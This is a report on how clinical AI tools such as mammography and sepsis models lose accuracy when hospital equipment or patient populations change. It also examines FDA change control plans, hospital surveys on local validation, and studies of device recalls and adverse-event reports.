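The researchers gave the company a set of local examinations, including 200 confirmed cancers, and the company proposed a new threshold of 0.2938. This also revealed that the share of women Mia flagged had jumped suddenly on four of the five machines, each time on a different date. The researchers found from the information stored with the images that each jump coincided with an upgrade of the machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Mia flagged between 8.3% and 13.2% of women each month before the upgrade and between 23.8% and 38.6% afterwards.

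The different dates are good evidence that the upgrade was the cause, since a change in the local population would have affected all the machines at once. The human readers were as accurate as before, so they would have had little reason to suspect that the images had changed.

The company then set one threshold for each software version, 0.2712 before the upgrade and 0.4319 after it. The data from after the upgrade included too few cancers to set the second threshold reliably, so the researchers supplied 35 more. The table shows the results on 45,444 examinations that the company had not used to set the thresholds.

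| | Women flagged | Cancers flagged, out of 303 found at screening |
|---|---|---|
| Mia, original threshold | 48.3% | 298 |
| Mia, one threshold per software version | 13.0% | 277 |
| First human reader | 5.4% | 261 |

The correction removed almost three-quarters of the flags, but Mia then flagged 21 fewer cancers. The share of women flagged still exceeded the British screening programme's 9% limit, although Mia also flagged 47 of 138 cancers that were found only between screening rounds. Because the study used old images, the errors did not affect any woman's care.

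The same service later used Mia on current patients. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI looked for cancers that two human readers had missed, and helped find 11 among 10,889 women. Because of the earlier findings, the service paused all changes to its mammography machines during the study. The company advised recalibrating the AI first, but the researchers lacked the time and approvals, so they reused thresholds from the old data.

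Mia then flagged 14.6% of women, up from 13.0%. De Vries and colleagues suggest that chance or another change in the machines' software explains the rise, but the AI had also moved from version 2 to version 3. Separately, an old coding error unrelated to the model disconnected the machines after 30 minutes of inactivity, so images from 4,992 women never reached the AI.

### Old thresholds at twelve London sites

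A more recent case ended better because the team had planned ahead. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team ran Google's mammography AI silently at 12 London screening sites from November 2023 to February 2024. They set the initial thresholds using examinations from around 2016.

The team knew that the thresholds might be out of date, so it planned to review them after about two weeks. It would not yet know which women would turn out to have cancer, so it judged the thresholds by the share of women the AI flagged. The team wanted that share to be at most 2 percentage points higher than the first human reader's.

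| | First human reader | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Service 1, initial threshold | 3.8% | 11.3% |
| Service 1, adjusted threshold | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| Service 2, initial threshold | 5.3% | 12.3% |
| Service 2, adjusted threshold | 4.7% | 10% |

The adjustment barely met the target at the first service and clearly missed it at the second. As in Aberdeen, the AI still ranked the women well, with an AUC of 0.98 in both the old and new data.

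Kelly and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, think several changes since 2016 contributed, including newer machines, human readers who called back fewer healthy women, and a different mix of cases. In their older data, the AI flagged 6.3% of women scanned on one machine and 10.9% of those scanned on its successor. The Aberdeen case involved the same two models of machine, so products from two companies had trouble with the same change of equipment.

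### Would a change control plan have caught these failures?

| Case | What changed | Who noticed, and when | Would a plan have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's first version, low accuracy | The hospital and the definition of sepsis | Michigan researchers, who published three years after release | No; the problem was in the original release |
| Epic's first version, pandemic alerts | The patients | Nurses, within three to four weeks | Only if it required monitoring between updates |
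| Mia in Aberdeen | The machines' software | Researchers, when they analysed old data | Only if it tracked the machines' software |
| Google's AI in London | Machines, readers and case mix | The study team, after about two weeks | Yes, if it included the same early check |

A change control plan governs how a company changes its own model. None of these failures began with such a change, so the plan's acceptance tests would never have run. The monitoring the FDA expects in a plan could have helped, but the company would have needed information that only the hospital had, such as the nurses' complaints or the date of a machine upgrade. A good plan for an imaging model would therefore require the company to ask its customers about new equipment and software, and to retest the model when they report any.

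Epic's first version could hardly have had such a plan in April 2020. Congress did not authorise such plans until December 2022, and Healthcare Dive reports that FDA guidance issued that year brought software for predicting sepsis under the agency's oversight.

A plan would be more useful for Epic's second version, because fine-tuning at each hospital is a local update like the ventilator example in the FDA's guidance. The plan could require a minimum sensitivity at every site before the alerts go live. A test at one site with one threshold would not be enough, because the thresholds that gave the same sensitivity ranged from 14 to 37.

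### The argument for repeated local validation

These cases are the strongest practical argument for having each hospital test a model on its own patients before using it and at intervals afterwards. Researchers have traditionally relied on external validation, which tests a model on patients from somewhere other than where it was developed. But a good result in Ohio is only indirect evidence of how a model will perform in Michigan, and the Aberdeen case shows that even a local result can stop being valid on the day of a software upgrade. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* describes growing calls for testing at each site before deployment and throughout a model's use. *From bedside to bench* likewise argues that no tool is ever "fully validated", because patients and care keep changing.

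Mass General Brigham's silent test is a good example of the first check because the hospital can choose a threshold or reject the model before anyone relies on it. Later checks are harder because staff are already acting on the alerts. For example, Wong, Currey and colleagues could not run both versions of Epic's model silently because the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

The most obvious objection is the resources this requires. AMIA (2026), an American association for medical informatics, lists limited access to representative data, insufficient infrastructure, gaps in staff readiness and weak governance among the barriers to using AI in care. The Aberdeen team had experienced researchers, data from the same site and a company advising it to recalibrate, but it could not do so in time. A small hospital with no data scientists would find this much harder.

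The simplest checks can catch some of the worst failures. The London team found its problem by counting flags, without waiting for diagnoses. If an AI normally flags 5% of women and the rate doubles, about 400 examinations are enough to notice, because they would produce around 40 flags instead of 20, and chance alone would rarely produce more than 30. Counting flags would have revealed the problems in Aberdeen and London within weeks, though it cannot show whether the AI has started to miss cancers.

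Small samples are a harder problem to fix. Mass General Brigham's two smallest hospitals, both rural, had 102 sepsis cases between them in the five and a half months of the test. Showing that a model with 90% sensitivity exceeds a minimum of 85% requires 223 cases. At that rate, the two hospitals would need about a year to collect them together, or about two years each to do so separately. Kelly and colleagues estimate that a fair test of a mammography AI needs 150 to 200 cancers found at screening in every subgroup. At the detection rate in their data, that would mean screening about 19,000 to 25,000 women per subgroup.

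Sharing the work helps with cost and sample size. The rural hospitals in Massachusetts did not need their own data scientists because the larger system tested the model for all nine of its hospitals. The Aberdeen researchers proposed a national framework with representative data to help set thresholds for British screening. The University of Glasgow describes a British trial of several mammography AIs that will include 660,000 women. Such a trial could establish which thresholds suit which machines, and each site would then confirm that its own rates match.

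The best objection to making local validation a legal duty is still that some hospitals have much less capacity to do it than others. The nine-hospital study of Epic's first version suggested that it may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients, but many of those hospitals are small and would struggle to prove that it works. If the law required every hospital to run a full test, some would give up useful models and others would treat the test as paperwork. The law could realistically require almost any hospital to count alerts and report changes in equipment. Larger networks or the manufacturer could then run the full tests and report local results separately wherever there are enough cases.

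### Gottlieb's proposal for academic medical centres

Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has proposed that Congress create a separate legal framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. He thinks these models should be neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* summarises his 2026 article in *JAMA Health Forum*. Three experts who spoke to RAPS supported the idea.

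This would fill a gap, because the FDA never reviews many of these models. Device law is designed for a company that sells one product to many customers, but a hospital can correct its own model without waiting for a supplier. It would be sensible to replace an application for each significant change with a duty to validate the model locally, keep records of each version and monitor the results.

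But the proposal would not have covered the failures described here, because all of them involved commercial products. It could also be hard to separate commercial models from those developed by hospitals. At Mass General Brigham, Epic chose the design and inputs of the sepsis model, while the hospital trained it on local patients, so both could claim to have developed it. If fine-tuning counted as development, a commercial product might fall outside device law.

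The proposal also favours the hospitals that need the least help. Academic centres employ most of the people who can run these tests, and lighter rules for those centres would do little for a community hospital with a purchased model. Any framework should require a model to be validated again when it moves to another hospital, even within the same health system.

*Regulation of artificial intelligence in healthcare* proposes an alternative based on CLIA, the US rules for clinical laboratories. CLIA regulates the quality of testing at the laboratory that performs it. Similar rules for AI could apply wherever clinicians use a model, whoever built it. They would fit the Michigan and Aberdeen cases better than a framework limited to academic centres, although small hospitals would still need help to comply.

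### How common such failures are

These cases do not show how often such models fail. The two studies of Epic's second version cover 18 hospitals, while hundreds of hospitals use it, and all 18 belong to health systems with researchers who could do the analysis. Much of the evidence on the first version comes from Michigan, which supplied the 2021 validation, the account of the pause and some of the data on alerts in 24 hospitals. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* notes that most studies of AI in mammography cover one site and one type of machine.

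The published cases could exaggerate the problem, because dramatic failures interest journal editors more than models that work as expected. They could also understate it, because hospitals that never check their models do not find failures to report. The cases also do not show how many patients were harmed. The Scottish and London errors occurred in tests that did not affect care, and neither study of Epic's second version measured whether the alerts saved lives. Estimating how often models fail would require results from a representative sample of hospitals, including those that checked and found nothing wrong.

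## Audits and surveys: how many devices have plans and who checks performance

Case reports come from the few hospitals that have studied their models closely. Audits of FDA documents and national surveys of hospitals cover far more devices and hospitals, but in much less depth. An audit counts the devices whose paperwork mentions a plan or describes the test patients, and a survey counts the hospitals whose staff say they check their models. Neither involves running a model on patient data, so a device with perfect paperwork could still perform badly.

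### Counting the plans

In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) searched FDA databases for AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. Of the 794 they found, 43 (5.4%) had an authorised change control plan (Eglovitch 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*).

Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found a much higher share. They read the FDA's public summaries for 168 devices authorised in 2024 and found plans in 28 (16.7%). *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* covers only radiology and found 34 plans, 22 of them from 2025. These counts are inconsistent, because 28 plans in 2024 and at least 22 in 2025 would bring the three-year total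 to at least 50, not 43.

Errors in the FDA's records may explain part of the gap. For nine of the 34 radiology devices, the public database listed no plan although the device's summary described one. The FDA also mistakenly marked two other devices as having plans and later corrected this by letter. If the database missed plans at the same rate in every specialty, and Dabek and colleagues relied on it, the true share would be about 7%.

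The higher figure, 16.7%, also has a problem because the list behind it was probably incomplete. Almarie and colleagues downloaded the list in May 2025 and counted 125 radiology devices for 2024, while the radiology review counted 183 using a list from April 2026. The missing devices would make 16.7% an overestimate, though adding them would not bring it down to 5%. By any of these counts, most new AI devices have no plan.

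### What the public can see of a plan

The FDA publishes a summary of each authorised application, not the plan itself. Dabek and colleagues checked the public information for four elements. They found a list of modifications for 90% of plans, a modification protocol for 83%, a plan for notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. Overall, 72% reported all four. (The FDA's guidance counts notification as part of the protocol.)

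Among the plans that described notification, 70% used changes to the labelling or instructions, 33% a message in the software's interface, 30% direct correspondence and 18% release notes. More than half used at least two of these methods. Labelling is the least useful method for a hospital that wants to test an update before relying on it, because someone has to notice that the instructions have changed.

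The 72% measures disclosure, because a plan may contain elements that its summary omits. The FDA would be unlikely to authorise a plan with no protocol, and companies have commercial reasons to publish as little as they can. In the radiology review, for example, the summary for a product called Acorn 3D did not describe its plan at all, but the summary for a later version of the product did.

The radiology review also scored each summary from 0 to 8 for how fully it documented the plan, the test data, the testing in realistic settings, and the monitoring after release. The average was 5. Of the 34 summaries, 26 described the planned changes specifically. Monitoring was by far the weakest area. The review's abstract says continuous monitoring was absent from the summaries, although its table of individual devices lists some monitoring for three of them. At least 31 summaries therefore gave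 a hospital no indication of how the company would notice an update failing on that hospital's patients.

None of the counts measure how often companies use the plans they have. The maker of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, did use its plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, the updated version had to meet the same endpoints for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original. The company also had to show that the new version was no worse than the previous one in subgroups. No patient could appear in both the training and test data, but the two sets could include patients from the same hospital.

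### Why so few companies have one

Dabek and colleagues call the low use of plans a possible "missed opportunity" and conclude that "unidentified barriers" remain. They found that manufacturers with different levels of experience had obtained plans, and the 28 plans in the 2024 audit came from companies in nine countries. It therefore seems unlikely that only large American firms know how to write one.

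Timing is the best-supported explanation. About two-thirds of the radiology plans date from the year after the FDA's final guidance. Those plans amount to roughly 9% of the 253 radiology authorisations in 2025, so use appears to be rising. Almarie and colleagues also blame the newness of the FDA's expectations and companies' uncertainty about how to manage a changing model under them. The FDA has since refused a petition to exempt computer-aided detection software from 510(k) review, which gives companies that had hoped for the exemption more reason to write a plan.

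Many companies may also have few significant updates to plan. *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on monitoring medical AI, notes that manufacturers generally lock their models after authorisation. The radiology review allows a rough check of this. It found 1,080 FDA submissions for 870 distinct devices, and 740 of those devices appeared only once, so about 85% had never returned to the FDA under the same name. The other 130 devices accounted for 340 submissions, and their makers could have avoided some of the 210 repeat submissions with a plan.

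But the 85% is weaker evidence than it looks. The review counted a renamed product as a new device, and many devices were too recent to need an update. A device would also appear only once if its company wanted to retrain the model but thought a new application was too expensive.

The cost of specifying the tests is a plausible barrier, but neither Dabek and colleagues nor Almarie and colleagues measured it. The time a plan saves is easier to estimate. The median 510(k) review in 2024 took 151 days. A company that retrains its model every three months could avoid many reviews. One that expects a single significant update in the next three years would save about five months, and only if it correctly predicted the update, so skipping the plan may be sensible.

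Some changes are minor enough to need no submission, and a company that makes only those would have no use for a plan. An audit of the FDA's public databases cannot count these changes because the databases don't record them. It also cannot count plans that companies dropped during review, because the databases list only authorised devices. Timing and a shortage of significant updates probably explain much of the low use of plans, but finding out how much the cost matters would take a survey of manufacturers.

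### What summaries disclose about the test patients

Public summaries often omit what a hospital would need to know to tell whether a company tested its model on patients like its own. Of the 168 devices from 2024, 73 (43.5%) had summaries that reported the patients' sex, and 26 (15.5%) had summaries that reported race or ethnicity. Only 49 (29.2%) had summaries that gave both sensitivity and specificity, though these measures wouldn't normally apply to some devices, such as those that improve image quality.

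Results by subgroup must be even rarer, because a summary cannot give results by race or sex without reporting those characteristics. At most 15.5% of the summaries could have given results by race, and at most 43.5% by sex. Almarie and colleagues say that structured reporting by subgroup is absent. They also cite a review in which nine of 11 studies of heart-related AI found significant performance differences between racial or ethnic groups. In some, sensitivity differed by as much as 13 percentage points between Black and White patients.

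Disclosure seems to be improving. An earlier review of 692 devices authorised between 1995 and 2023 found race or ethnicity reported for 3.6% of them. Different teams did the two counts, so the exact increase is uncertain.

Information about test sites matters just as much for population mismatch, especially since foreign companies made 97 of the 168 devices. A hospital can't tell from a company's nationality alone whether it tested its device on American patients, though a foreign company may well have done so. Among the 34 radiology devices with plans, the summaries for 20 described using past data on real-world cases from several sites. That is better than the general record on demographics would suggest, but a summary might still omit how results differed between the sites.

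### What hospitals say they check

The best national figures on local testing come from the American Hospital Association's annual information technology survey. In 2023, 58% of nonfederal general hospitals responded (2,547 hospitals), and in 2024, 51% did (2,253). The survey asks hospitals that use predictive models what share of those models have been evaluated with data from "your hospital or health system".

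In *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) analysed both years. Among hospitals with such models, the share that had tested all or most of them rose from 62.6% to 70.7% for accuracy and from 45% to 56.9% for bias. In 2024, 58.1% said they evaluated or monitored all or most of their models after deployment.

Including hospitals that had tested only some or a few of their models raises the 2024 shares to 82% for accuracy, 74% for bias and 79% for monitoring. Another 15% answered "don't know" for accuracy, 21% for bias and 18% for monitoring, leaving few hospitals that answered "none". Huang and colleagues also found that 16.8% of hospitals in 2024 were unsure who had developed their models. These hospitals are unlikely to know which patients the developers trained the models on.

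Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, report that 2,351 hospitals (55%) responded to the 2025 survey. They estimate that 69% of hospitals used predictive AI and 77% used generative AI, mostly to write notes from recorded conversations between doctors and patients. Their paper does not cover local evaluation, so the 2024 figures are still the most useful on who checks performance.

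### Hospitals with fewer resources test less

The national averages hide large differences between hospitals. Among hospitals that used predictive models in 2024, the table shows the share that said they had done each check for all or most of their models. Critical access hospitals are very small and usually in remote areas.

| Type of hospital | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
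| Part of a health system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Urban | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Rural | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| At least 400 beds | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| Critical access | 59% | 47% | 47% |

Belonging to a health system makes more difference than a hospital's size or location, and the gap between system and independent hospitals is growing. From 2023 to 2024, accuracy testing rose from 66% to 76% at system hospitals but fell from 44% to 41% at independent ones. The national improvement therefore came from system hospitals, which could already call on a larger organisation. Independent hospitals are also less likely to use predictive AI, which limits the harm somewhat. In 2024, 37% of them had it in their record systems, compared with 86% of system hospitals.

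Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* describes a *Health Affairs* study of the 2023 answers, which found more local testing at hospitals with higher profit margins and at those that had developed their own models. The study covered 2,425 hospitals, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health. Population mismatch calls for the opposite pattern, because a hospital that buys a model has more need to check it than one that built a model from its own records.

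### How far to trust the answers

Some of these figures are probably too high. Huang and colleagues found that hospitals that didn't respond to the survey were more often small, rural and independent. They gave more weight to responding hospitals of those kinds, but weighting cannot correct for unmeasured differences. Hospitals proud of their testing may be more willing to answer, for example. If only half of the non-responding hospitals with predictive models had tested most of those models for accuracy, the national figure for 2024 would be about 61% instead of 71%.

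For-profit hospitals gave suspiciously uniform answers. In 2024, 83% said they tested their models for accuracy, 83% said they tested for bias and 81% said they monitored them. Hospitals with every other type of owner reported much less testing for bias than for accuracy. One likely reason for the uniformity is that a few large chains gave the same answers for all their hospitals. If so, the survey has fewer independent observations than responses.

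The phrase "or health system" also allows a small rural hospital to truthfully answer yes if its system tested the model on patients from a big city hospital. Pooled data barely helped the rural hospitals in Brown and colleagues' Tennessee study, but a survey could still record those hospitals as having evaluated the model locally.

Cut-offs and question wording also affect the results. Researchers often count a hospital as testing its models only if it has tested most or all of them, as *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* did with the 2024 answers. Under this rule, a hospital that tested its only model is counted, but one that tested nine of its 20 is not. Wording may explain why the share of hospitals with predictive AI integrated into their record systems appeared to fall from 71% in 2024 to 57% in 2025. The 2025 survey had begun to ask separately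 about AI outside the record system, and some hospitals probably moved their models to that category rather than switching them off.

Pennic (2026), in *CCM and KLAS Research Report*, describes an industry survey which found that 93% of health systems deploy AI but fewer than half have a dedicated data environment for testing it. Hospitals can evaluate a model without one, for example by comparing a month of alerts with patients' charts, but the survey suggests that many of the evaluations behind the 71% were fairly basic.

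Even if a hospital truthfully reports that it tests its model, a yes doesn't show how well the model performed or how recent the test was. A survey would count the Michigan hospital where researchers found that Epic's sepsis model performed poorly, along with a hospital whose model had passed every test and one that last tested its model three years and several versions ago.

The American Hospital Association (2026) has improved the questionnaire by asking hospitals what share of their AI tools they have development and testing information for, such as details of the training data. The answers could show how many hospitals are able to compare a model's training population with their own patients. But the monitoring question now covers "accuracy, bias or impact", so a hospital that tracks only how much time a tool saves could answer yes. The questionnaire still doesn't ask whether hospitals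 repeat their tests when a company releases a new version.

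## Recalls and adverse event reports

Companies recall devices when something has gone wrong or might go wrong, so recalls are a more direct sign of failure than missing paperwork. The FDA publishes recall records and the reports it receives of injuries and malfunctions. But both include only problems that someone noticed, and the reporting system developed around hardware such as stents and hip implants.

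### Two studies of nearly the same devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched the 950 AI devices on the FDA's list in November 2024 to the agency's recall database. Companies had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), in 182 recall events. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7) for devices whose public FDA summary reported no clinical validation, whether on past patients' data or in a prospective trial. This figure is adjusted for the type of company, the medical specialty and whether clearance came before 2020.

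About 43% of the recall events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the figure for 510(k) devices in general. Part of this difference could arise because many AI devices are too new to have had a late recall. However, the early risk still looks real in the researchers' survival analysis, which accounts for length of follow-up. They estimated that companies recall 3.4% of devices in the first year, another 3.1% over the next two years and another 1.7% over the two after that.

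Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a much weaker association. They studied 903 devices authorised by August 2024, of which companies had recalled 43 (4.8%). Devices with missing information about a clinical study had a hazard ratio of 1.39, meaning that their rate of recall at any given time was 39% higher than that of devices with a reported study. The 95% credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval, was 0.84 to 3.52, which includes 1 (no effect). The researchers still classed this as a higher risk because they required only an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1.

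| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices recalled | 60 of 950 | 43 of 903 |
| Unit of counting | Each pairing of a recall number with a device | Each device once |
| Outcome in the model | Whether the company ever recalled the device | Time from authorisation to recall |
| Main result | Odds ratio 2.8 (1.6 to 4.7) | Hazard ratio 1.39 (0.84 to 3.52) |
| Type of model | Ordinary logistic regression with four factors | Bayesian survival model with more than 30 factors |

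Lee and colleagues can count one fault as three events if it affects three products. This explains why they have so many events, but not why they found 17 more recalled devices than Ren and colleagues in almost the same list. Ren and colleagues took their recalls from an earlier study, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, and the two teams probably matched recalls to devices in different ways. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reported a third count, 40 recalled devices out of 691 (5.8%). A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department "is not able to confirm" Lee and colleagues' numbers.

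Whether a study reports odds ratios or hazard ratios also matters little here, because the two are usually close when an event is rare. The raw data in the two studies agree quite well. In Ren and colleagues' data, companies recalled 2.6% of the devices with a reported clinical study, 7.8% of those without one and 7.2% of those with missing information. Combining the last two groups gives an odds ratio of about 3.1, slightly higher than Lee and colleagues' 2.8.

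Most of the difference therefore comes from the statistical models. Ren and colleagues used a method that pulls weak associations towards zero, which is sensible with only 43 recalls and more than 30 factors. They also adjusted for whether a device includes hardware, which Lee and colleagues did not. Companies recalled 12.1% of devices that combine software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of standalone software. If devices with hardware are also less likely to report a clinical study, hardware could explain some of the association that Lee and colleagues found.

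Ren and colleagues' model may adjust for too much, though, because it also adjusts for problems that users and manufacturers had reported about each device. If poor validation leads to faults, and reports of those faults lead to recalls, then holding the reports constant removes part of the effect that the study was meant to measure. The hazard ratio of 1.39 could therefore be too low, while the odds ratio of 2.8 could be too high because of hardware.

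### How many recalls involve an update?

At first sight, almost none of the 182 events involved software updates. Lee and colleagues classified 109 as diagnostic or measurement errors, 44 as delayed or lost functions, 14 as physical hazards and 13 as biochemical hazards. That leaves at most two for their fifth category, changes after release. A chart in the paper labels this category "Marketing", so even those two may not have involved software updates.

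But most of these categories describe what went wrong, not how the fault got into the device. If an update caused a heart monitor to miss dangerous rhythms, the recall would count as a diagnostic error. The FDA's own root-cause codes are better for identifying how a fault arose. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) uses them to sort 162 recalls of AI devices with 510(k) clearance.

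| FDA root cause | Recalls |
|---|---|
| Software design | 68 (42%) |
| Still under investigation by the company | 37 (23%) |
| Design or control of the manufacturing process | 22 (14%) |
| Device design | 13 (8%) |
| Changes to software | 7 (4%) |
| Changes to processes, suppliers or labelling | 4 (2%) |
| Everything else | 11 (7%) |

Changes of all kinds account for 11 of the 162 recalls, or 7%, compared with 5% for all 510(k) devices. Chen and colleagues treat this as relatively high, but a 5% rate would give about eight recalls, and chance could easily explain the other three.

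The real share could be larger. Companies had not yet identified a cause for 37 of the recalls, and the "software design" code does not show whether a fault was there from the start or began with a later version. The FDA can also revise the cause until a recall is closed, and 59% of the events that Lee and colleagues studied were still open.

An even larger gap comes from updates that never enter the recall database, a limitation Lee and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a company's March release makes its model worse at some hospitals, and its June release repairs the damage. If the company presents the June release as a routine improvement, no recall is recorded. The June release may legally be a recall, but the company makes that judgement first and may not know about the harm. A hospital can also protect its patients without a recall, as Michigan's did when it switched off its sepsis alerts.

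*Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* found that one additional FDA-approved modification a year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall and a 32% higher risk of the most serious class of recall. This doesn't prove that the modifications caused the recalls, since companies may modify troubled devices more often, and most of the devices were not AI. But the FDA had approved all the modifications, so the result is at least a reason not to assume that a reviewed change is safe.

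### Algorithm changes in FDA records

The clearest case of a changed algorithm involves the Zio AT, a patch that records a patient's heartbeat and reports abnormal rhythms. In its warning letter *iRhythm Technologies, Inc* (2023), the FDA objected to a change the maker had made in September 2019. The company had adjusted an algorithm "based on available data" to improve its performance, and had not filed a new 510(k) because it saw no significant effect on clinical outcomes. The FDA disagreed because the new version might miss abnormal rhythms or detect them incorrectly, and said the company needed data from patients to show that performance had not declined.

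In the letter, the FDA also objected that iRhythm advertised the Zio AT for "high-risk patients", whom the agency considered a new patient population. It had cleared the device for people outside critical care who did not need real-time monitoring. This is close to a population mismatch, but the FDA was objecting to the patients iRhythm advertised the device for, not to those whose data the company had used to adjust the algorithm.

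A researcher who looked only at recalls would have missed both problems. iRhythm did recall the device's instructions, but the record reproduced in AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0183-2023* describes a labelling update about delayed notifications and a limit on wireless transmissions, and doesn't mention the algorithm. The FDA cleared updates to the Zio AT's design in October 2024 (Philpott, 2024, *iRhythm secures 510(k) clearance for Zio device updates after FDA warning*), five years after the algorithm change.

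In another case, the update itself led to the recall. The FDA had cleared only version 1.2.1 of CARA, software for analysing retinal images. According to FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall* (2022), the company recalled version 4.7.2 because it had AI features that might lack authorisation. The record concerns a single customer in California. The FDA gave the cause as "No Marketing Application", a legal fault that doesn't show whether the AI worked. Chen and colleagues found no AI recalls with this cause, so their study probably left CARA out. They began with the FDA's list of AI devices, which may never include a product that gains AI through an unauthorised update.

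FDA's *Nihon Kohden Digital Health Solutions, LLC* (2026) is a warning letter about software that monitors patients and detects abnormal heart rhythms. The FDA had cleared the software to receive data only from the company's own devices, but the company advertised it as compatible with other makers' devices. The agency warned that untested devices could lead to incorrect measurements and misdiagnosis. It also objected to an update that let users silence alarms. Equipment is part of the deployment population, so this is a kind of mismatch, but the FDA did not suggest that the company had retrained a model.

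One of the most serious recalls involved no change to an algorithm. Software from a Philips subsidiary analyses recordings from wearable heart monitors and passes them to technicians for review. Between July 2022 and July 2024, it failed to pass on some events because an analysis step was switched off, according to AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0708-2025* (2025). Philips called this a configuration issue. MedTech Dive reported that the FDA linked the recall to 109 injuries and two deaths. Counting the events that reached technicians might have revealed the fault, which testing the algorithm alone would not have done.

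Even a software change that fixes a hazard can require a new application to the FDA. RAPS (2025) reported that ICU Medical changed the software in its infusion pumps to remove a hazard after a serious recall, and the FDA objected that the company had not submitted the new version for clearance. The pumps were not AI devices, but the same rule applies to a company that retrains a model because it fails in one group of patients. Unless an authorised change control plan covers the fix, the company may have to wait for clearance while the old version stays in use.

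The consultancy Innolitics searched all 3,612 distinct warning letters in the FDA's online database and reports 64 in which the agency rejected a company's decision that a change needed no new submission (*A note too far*, 2026). Fourteen of them involved software, but none was for retraining a cleared model. The exact counts deserve some caution because Innolitics used AI to classify the letters and sells advice on whether changes need a new submission. It also notes that inspections lag by years and that many disagreements never become public.

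None of these records lists the cause of a failure as a mismatch between the patients an AI was trained on and the patients it was used on. The way companies and the FDA record failures probably leaves such mismatches out, though it is also possible that they rarely cause enough harm to attract attention.

### Why population mismatch would not show up

The FDA's list of root causes for device recalls has no entry for unrepresentative training data. Chen and colleagues list 42 causes across all device recalls, including separate ones for packaging design and labelling mix-ups. A company whose model failed in older women would probably have to choose "software design", which is the listed cause of 42% of AI recalls.

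The company's explanation could help, but it is often vague. In October 2025 the maker of DermaSensor, a device that helps doctors assess possible skin cancers, began a recall because the device might "not meet specifications", leading to incorrect results or delayed referrals. That wording would fit a model that missed cancers on dark skin, but the record, reproduced in RecallCheck's *FDA Recall #Z-0583-2026* (2025), lists nine affected units, which suggests a fault in particular devices rather than in the model.

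Researchers usually cannot fill the gap from the original application either. Only 13 of the 43 recalled devices in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* had a reported clinical study. One of those studies reported results by sex, and two reported them by age.

One advantage of adverse event reports is that hospitals and patients can file them, as well as companies. Manufacturers must report a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains why a poorly calibrated model may never meet these criteria. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, and only 30 of them have it. The model clearly overestimates the risk, but no single patient's outcome can show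 this, because a patient whose risk really is 80% still has a one-in-five chance of being healthy. Reports would miss the inflated risks at Hospital B in the earlier example for the same reason, since each form covers one patient and has no place to compare many.

Babic and colleagues examined 943 reports about AI devices that the FDA had cleared between 2010 and 2023. Many of the reports lacked basic information, and the gaps were larger than in reports about medical devices in general.

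| Information missing from reports | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

The paper's own counts give 65% rather than 73% for the second row, which is still well above the figure for other devices. The missing location is the most serious gap for population mismatch. If an update harmed patients at small rural hospitals, an analyst could not group the reports by type of hospital to find out. The analyst would also need to know which software version was running and which group each patient belonged to. Recall records often list the version, as CARA's does, but Babic and colleagues found no way to use the event reports to track differences in error rates by age, sex or ethnicity.

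The number of reports is also a poor guide to risk. Two products, one that identifies microbes and one that measures blood glucose, account for 594 of the 943 reports. Babic and colleagues caution that the makers of these products may simply be more diligent about reporting. Users caused some of the glucose meter's reported malfunctions, for example by using expired test strips. Two reports recorded a death, but in both the patient's family indicated that the device was not the cause. A platform for monitoring patients' heart rates had only two reports, but in both it had failed to send an emergency alert.

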